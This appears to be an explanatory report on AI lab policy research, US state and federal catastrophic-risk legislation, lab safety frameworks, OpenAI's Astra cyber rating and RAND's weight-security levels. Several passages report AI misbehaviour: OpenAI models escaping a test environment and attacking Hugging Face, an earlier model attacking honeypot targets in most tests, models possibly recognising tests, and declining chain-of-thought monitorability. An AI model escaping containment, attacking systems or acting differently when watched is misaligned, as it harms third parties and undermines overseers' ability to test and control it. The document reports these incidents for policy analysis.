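# Policy research at AI companies, AI security, and what regulation can do about catastrophic risk

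## What policy researchers at AI labs do, and what counts as a catastrophe

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are known as frontier developers, or labs. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Policy researchers at a lab study how its models could cause large-scale harm, and which company rules or laws would reduce that harm. They may advise the executives who decide what to build and when to release it, and may also publish proposals for laws that would bind those executives.

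That double role raises two questions: whether policy research inside a lab changes what the lab does, and whether law can change what labs do when research alone does not. The US Congress was considering the second question in December 2026. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reported that several bills and drafts were circulating, with no consensus on which of their ideas could pass.

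### Models, weights and release

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that produce nothing useful. During training, software runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law on frontier models usually known as SB 53, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Weights are stored in computer files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

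SB 53 defines a "frontier" model by the computing power used to train it, which must exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law, sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>, but applies it only to companies whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

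Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on what models can do might make more sense. California's legislators likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

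Between training and public release there is often a third stage, internal deployment, in which the lab uses a model for its own work. SB 53 distinguishes this from release. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which excludes the lab's own use and access given to outsiders mainly for testing. A rule that applied only on release day would miss the work done with a model before then, which can be extensive. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of effort for every workday of human labour, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself.)

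A lab can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests to the model, or by publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, the lab has no practical way to recall the copies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that had not become law by December 2026, lists publishing the weights as one kind of change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

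### Four kinds of work inside a lab

Miles Brundage describes his policy work at OpenAI in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He led policy research there, and then a team called AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, and led the work on the company's first several system cards. A system card is a document a lab publishes about a model's abilities, risks and test results. Producing one is a typical task for a policy researcher, because someone has to decide which harms to include and what the public should learn about them.

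Lobbying aims to win a vote or a signature. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders in June 2026, the same week the company published a blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026) describes the meetings in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology about the blueprint. Anthropic says it has advocated for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice.

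Technical safety researchers work on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, includes a goal for 1 October 2026 that concerns Claude's "constitution", a text describing what kind of entity the company wants Claude to be. Researchers working on this goal have to find out whether Claude behaves as the text describes. Security engineers protect the company's systems. They might run a penetration test, a staged break-in that shows whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could get at the model's weights.

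Policy research is hardest to separate from lobbying. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint Khan comments on, analyzes risk but also makes a request to Congress, which includes preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Brundage thinks people are right to question policy ideas from industry, given the money at stake, and he grants that his own analysis was surely somewhat biased. He left OpenAI partly because its constraints on publishing had become too much for him, though he considers some constraints reasonable.

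Brundage's account is mixed on whether policy research inside a company matters. Red teaming and system cards became part of how OpenAI released its models, so the work had a practical influence. But he concluded that he could do more from outside, and that this is probably true more often of policy research than of safety or security work. This is only one person's account, and he still thought that most people offered a job at OpenAI should take it and that the company needs people inside who push for good policy.

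California's legislators explained in the text of SB 53 why they made reporting compulsory. The major developers had already published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, is one of these. But the legislators found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

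### The legal meaning of catastrophe

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a group of experts to draft a policy framework, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a much narrower attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

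Its definition of catastrophic risk has become the common reference point. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage or use of one, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

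Under the single-incident rule, one attack that injured a hundred people would qualify, but ten unrelated attacks that each injured ten would not. "Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only cause. Information that a person could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, nor do lawful activities of the federal government.

SB 53's definition also leaves a gap around hacking. It covers a cyberattack when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who closely directs a model through a break-in seems to fall outside it, however great the damage. The FRONTIER Act keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model must not help with, which would close much of that gap. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties.

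Most complaints about AI concern harms that fall below these thresholds or outside them, such as invasion of privacy, discrimination, everyday fraud and lost jobs. Khan notes that "safety" in OpenAI's blueprint likewise covers only the extreme cases. She finds this choice defensible, since those cases include the catastrophes, but also convenient for a company that sells AI products, because the neglected harms drive most AI regulation and its costs. A narrow definition is easier to administer, but it doesn't establish who deals with the other harms.

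### The four recurring risks

Anthropic's framework names four risks, and most 2026 proposals draw on some version of this list. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains the risks in plainer terms.

The first is biological weapons. Abilities that speed up the search for new drugs could also make it cheaper and easier to develop a dangerous virus, and anyone could use those abilities in a model without safeguards. The second is cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Such findings can help defenders repair their systems but also help attackers break in.

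Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. This was once the most speculative item on the list. By December 2026 the Associated Press was describing frontier models that had "gone rogue" in unauthorised cyberattacks. These attacks fell far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, but they were the same type of failure.

Automated AI research, the fourth risk, doesn't injure anyone directly, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. Anthropic includes it because it could accelerate or amplify the other three. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner, leaving people less time to test for them. AI that speeds up AI development is usually called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own metrics, it had an "automated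 research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Fortune, the company's next target is an automated researcher that can set its own research questions, by March 2028.

The lists do not match exactly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three domains and omits automated research, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds harmful manipulation. Automated research has still drawn attention in Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers several proposals that would ban recursive self-improvement, restrict it or require reports on it.

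Khan objects that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that even tests for weapons and cyber abilities lack agreed methods. A legal duty to watch for these risks can't bind anyone until someone can say what would count as finding them. OpenAI proposes that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop the methods. Anthropic recommends screening synthetic DNA orders to protect against biological attack and repairing widely used software to protect against cyberattack, but it admits that its plans for making society resilient to loss of control and recursive self-improvement are less developed.

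### Two senses of "AI security"

"AI security" can mean protecting AI models or protecting the world from them. Anthropic's framework uses "security" in the first sense. It describes weights and training systems as valuable targets, including for hostile governments, and recommends that developers guard them against theft and tampering by outsiders and their own staff. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 uses the second sense. It defines an AI security risk as the potential for AI to help substantially with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber weapons, or to disrupt critical infrastructure.

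A lab could secure its weights perfectly and still sell access to a model that helps a customer plan an attack. Theft of the weights makes misuse easier, because the thief gets the model without its safeguards. Testing a model for dangers can also weaken security, because outside testers need deep access to the model, and each person with that access adds a way for it to leak. Anthropic's proposal would therefore require the testers to meet security standards too.

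### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Miles Brundage joins OpenAI's policy team | Brundage |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic issues the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic |
| 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | California State Assembly |
| October 2024 | Brundage leaves OpenAI, which divides the AGI Readiness team among other teams | Brundage |
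| June 2025 | California's expert group publishes its final report | California State Assembly |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | California Legislature |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | National Law Review |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | The White House sends Congress a legislative framework on AI | Associated Press |
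| Early June 2026 | The White House issues an executive order on advanced AI | Khan |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI publishes its federal blueprint | OpenAI |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework | Khan |
| 23 July 2026 | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House | LegiScan |
| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, AI beyond human level | Crowell & Moring |
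| September 2026 | Six technology chiefs sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | Associated Press |
| November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in Congress | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 December 2026 | Congress still has no consensus on a federal AI law | Associated Press |

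## How policy research turns into a decision to release, restrict or withhold a model

A test result is only likely to change a release if people at the lab have agreed beforehand what it would mean. Labs try to reach that agreement in their safety frameworks. The details differ, but the reasoning usually runs through six steps:

1. A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and what help they would need from an AI model.
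2. A capability threshold marks the level of ability at which that help becomes dangerous.
3. Tests show whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, the lab has to put specific safeguards in place.
5. The lab decides whether to release the model, restrict it or withhold it.
6. A person or committee signs off on the decision.

### Cyberattack, step by step

OpenAI has published enough about its model GPT-6 Astra for outsiders to follow one threat, cyberattack, through all six steps.

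Breaking into a well-defended computer system often requires a zero-day vulnerability, which is a flaw the software's makers don't know about, and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Few people can find zero-days and write exploits for them, and this protects many systems. The threat model is that an AI model could give that skill to people who lack it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on the safety work before the model's release, adds the risk that the model breaks into systems without being asked.

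The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels, High and Critical. The research organisation METR, which tests frontier models, reproduces the definitions alongside those of other labs in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model creates a danger of a new kind. OpenAI requires strong safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model it requires them during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, either of these abilities makes a model Critical:

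- finding zero-days of every severity, and writing working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

To see whether Astra had these abilities, OpenAI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for flaws that are already public. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control of the software much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

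Human experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system that both had extra protection. Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

That rating meant OpenAI had to guard against both misuse and unauthorised action by the model. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of abuse. It also tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse roughly one in twelve, so preventing misuse also depends heavily on the classifiers. To prevent unauthorised action, OpenAI trained Astra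 to respect security restrictions and set up monitors that can stop it automatically.

The last step is sign-off. Under the OpenAI framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests on Astra and built the safeguards, then concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

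### From GPT-2 to twelve frameworks

Labs had no such frameworks in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The company released smaller versions first, watched for misuse, and published the full model that November. This staged release gave researchers some time to study the risks, but OpenAI had no published criteria for which abilities would justify holding a model back or what evidence would justify releasing it.

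Red teaming and system cards made later decisions better informed. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, several months of access to versions of the model, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Red teaming can find problems, but it doesn't determine which ones should stop a launch.

In 2023 METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its framework. That version created the Safety Advisory Group and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve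 companies had published frameworks.

METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development.

### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), differ widely, and all three have changed over time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

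| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3, effective 26 May 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, under revision since August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, current in December 2025 |
| Thresholds | Include help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) |
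| Response to risk | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Mitigations when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level |
| Who decides | Company leadership, with a trust that can request outside review of Risk Reports | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

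A model could cross one lab's threshold without crossing another's. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological weapons if it helps a novice with basic training make a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches Google DeepMind's comparable level if its help to people with low or medium resources would add to expected harm, on a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. A trial with novices could provide much of the evidence needed for OpenAI's threshold, while Google DeepMind's also requires an estimate of how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt.

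Anthropic's approach has changed the most. In the first version of its policy, it matched levels of capability to required safeguards and promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, as GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 weakened that promise and put more emphasis on Risk Reports, in which the company argues at length about how dangerous its models are.

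Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of sabotage by AI on a series of claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Such a report can take account of evidence that a simple threshold would miss, but it leaves more to the judgment of the company writing it.

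Outsiders have some say over that judgment. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that in April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its corporate governance, to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These powers let the trust scrutinise a decision but not block it.

Labs have also started to publish separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to Californian and European rules. The document covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's equivalent document has no binding provisions on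 internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the strictest parts of the labs' safety rules are still voluntary.

### What the research changed for Astra and Mythos

On 7 August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days and the views of experts. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

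In the meantime OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. When it cleared Astra for release, it planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions first only to a small group of testers, then to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. It also extended its monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

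It is hard to know how much of this the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the two-week pause followed that incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The limits on cyber functions are the clearest result of the research, because they apply to the abilities that earned Astra its rating. The framework did not require OpenAI to withhold a model with that rating, and OpenAI released it.

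These limits also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some ordinary work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. A security team trying to find a flaw before criminals do may have to wait for access.

Anthropic had faced a similar choice earlier in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. The research led Anthropic to withhold the model from the general public and give access, through Project Glasswing, to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

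Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos doesn't seem to have followed from a capability threshold. The policy changes Anthropic has logged include new or revised thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattack. The company has also said it can take measures its policy doesn't require, such as pausing development. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders restricted Mythos because they found the evidence alarming, whether or not a written rule obliged them to. Such discretion lets a lab respond to a danger its framework did not anticipate, but it gives outsiders no rule to hold the lab to in future cases.

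Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the delay of Mythos among decisions that show the company's commitment to safety. thezvi agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled the company to make several of them. Amodei acknowledges that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. A restricted release can both reduce risk and advertise how powerful a model is, so the decision alone doesn't show which motive mattered most.

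*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company is withholding altogether because more time is needed to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before public release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly recommends written safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

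### Thresholds that don't trigger and tests that miss

Astra's rating required considerable judgment. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems without giving a number, and the expert tests it has described involved one browser and one operating system. The company leaned towards caution, as it had in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though new models could be High risk (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). But a company more anxious to release the model could have read the same definition as supporting a lower rating.

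Anthropic has had similar trouble with automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but conceded that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable new models, so it did not have to wait for a clear answer about the threshold.

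Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy then introduced a new ambiguity. The threshold referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling the pace at which AI abilities grow or just doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress.

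Numerical thresholds would remove some of this doubt. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller AI company, rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. ExploitBench scores also can't distinguish a model that gets 100% from a stronger one, and contamination may have inflated the result.

Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Researchers call the effort to bring these out fully "elicitation", and METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A determined attacker would probably try both. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much, and began tracking these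 gaps.

The same review found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may be true, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to gain abilities that nobody has tested.

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, and accepts that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This possibility makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

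The attack on Hugging Face revealed another weakness, which is that labs may need strong safeguards before they can run the tests that show whether a model is dangerous. The agents broke into the company's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the test was evidently run without them. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the framework's strictest requirements for development did not apply to the models in the incident.

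OpenAI later built tests with honeypots, fake targets that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence if Astra recognised the traps.

OpenAI's monitors are meant to catch what training misses. They check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of unauthorised behaviour. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention a drop in the "monitorability" of Astra-class models, which one of them had worked to explain. If that drop continues, one of the main safeguards for these models will become less reliable as the models become more capable.

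### Researchers without authority or freedom to publish

Even a clear finding has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can overrule. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes the board's committee as "supposedly" having an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. In its November account of how it handles risk, OpenAI writes only that the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions and the committee "may" oversee them, so it isn't clear when either has to.

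Brundage's role at OpenAI was also advisory. He told executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do to prepare for AGI and where the gaps were. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. They may have broadly agreed with him about the problem, but that agreement had not been enough to solve it.

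He complained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications faced review from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He did not accuse the company of suppressing his work, and he had helped write several versions of its publication rules. He also hoped that independence would make him more persuasive, since people often dismiss warnings about rapid AI progress as hype when they come from the industry, but he lost access to some information about the latest systems.

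OpenAI said it supported his decision to pursue policy research outside the industry. When it split up his AGI Readiness team, the economic researchers moved under the company's chief economist, and some projects were due to go to a new team called Mission Alignment. The work could continue, but no single group was still responsible for advising on readiness as a whole.

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the company's head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff are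 responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether a team still exists to connect them. This matters when one model poses several kinds of risk at once.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

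The researchers dispute this. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they followed the working norms of the time and coordinated with board members and senior executives about their contact with outside organisations. They also deny leaking information to a news outlet about new OpenAI models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. OpenAI maintains that it found a breach beyond what their letter describes but has declined to debate the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

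Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and to work as they used to. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, many employees will avoid contact with outside experts if they can't tell what is allowed.

There is less public evidence about other labs. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal policy on noncompliance and retaliation, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. The policy helps only if employees trust it, and publishing it doesn't show that they do. Some outside criticism of Anthropic is public, though. Thezvi notes that METR questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

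In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.

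The terms give Apollo more freedom to publish than an employee would normally have, but not complete freedom. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi considers the four assessors good choices but argues that they still have less access than employees.

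## How labs protect model weights and development systems

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or access limits. The stolen copy would still refuse some requests at first, because refusals are trained into the weights. But the thief could retrain it to comply, and the developer would have no way to notice or intervene.

Theft is also far cheaper than development. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief would need to know its architecture, which the weights might reveal. The thief would also need computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models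 that were among the most capable of their time.

The size of model weights makes them easier to defend. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy, which gives a security team time to notice. Research ideas are harder to protect. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that some ideas could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

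### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and the experts rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should be able to stop.

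| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, minimum necessary access for each account |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
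| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements for AI data centres, though this does not mean that any lab can meet them.

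### What labs claim, and who checks

RAND designed its levels to fit the labs' safety frameworks, which at the time called for security in proportion to risk but had no concrete plans for it. Anthropic's framework used a similar scale. Anthropic explains that its AI Safety Level 2 covers opportunistic attempts to steal weights, and Level 3 covers sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. These correspond roughly to RAND's SL2 and SL3.

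Anthropic's Level 3 and RAND's SL3 differ on insiders. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first applied Level 3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. Anthropic changed a policy footnote that month so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so Anthropic's Level 3 was probably weaker than SL3.

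According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 of the policy reversed course and now requires Anthropic's security to protect against insiders. The company recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders too, including chief executives. It also recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, which is more than Anthropic's own Level 3 standard promised.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic devotes a section of its February 2026 risk report to the security of its weights, but it also grades its own progress towards its public safety goals. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates where labs stand on RAND's scale because nobody states it publicly. The speaker also says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops. A lab that allowed this would fall short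 of SL2.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to let fewer people reach the weights. At SL3, staff work with them through restricted software, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. This slows researchers who want to examine or modify a model directly. Some of RAND's experts insisted that access had to be cut to the low tens of people, but others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expects good restricted software to remove much of the conflict, since more people could use the weights without being able to copy them.

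A lab can isolate its computing clusters by blocking them from sending data to any outside destination that hasn't been approved. Research code often needs outside software and data, so a strict block interrupts ordinary work. The experts disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave. Some considered such limits extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

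Neither measure stops someone who has legitimate access and decides to abuse it. Insider-threat programmes monitor how employees use the weights, train employees to recognise suspicious approaches and give them ways to report concerns. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors. One drawback is reduced trust. At the higher security levels, RAND's experts argued most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. Heavy monitoring could also make researchers more reluctant to raise concerns, which is already a problem if Korbak and his colleagues are right about the mood at OpenAI.

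Penetration tests take less of researchers' time, though fixing the problems they find can add to it. RAND recommends outside reviews from SL2 upwards. From SL3, it recommends an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, which means trusting that team with details of the defences. Labs now also use AI for some of this work. Anthropic has had its own models look for weaknesses in its test environments since it developed Claude Mythos Preview.

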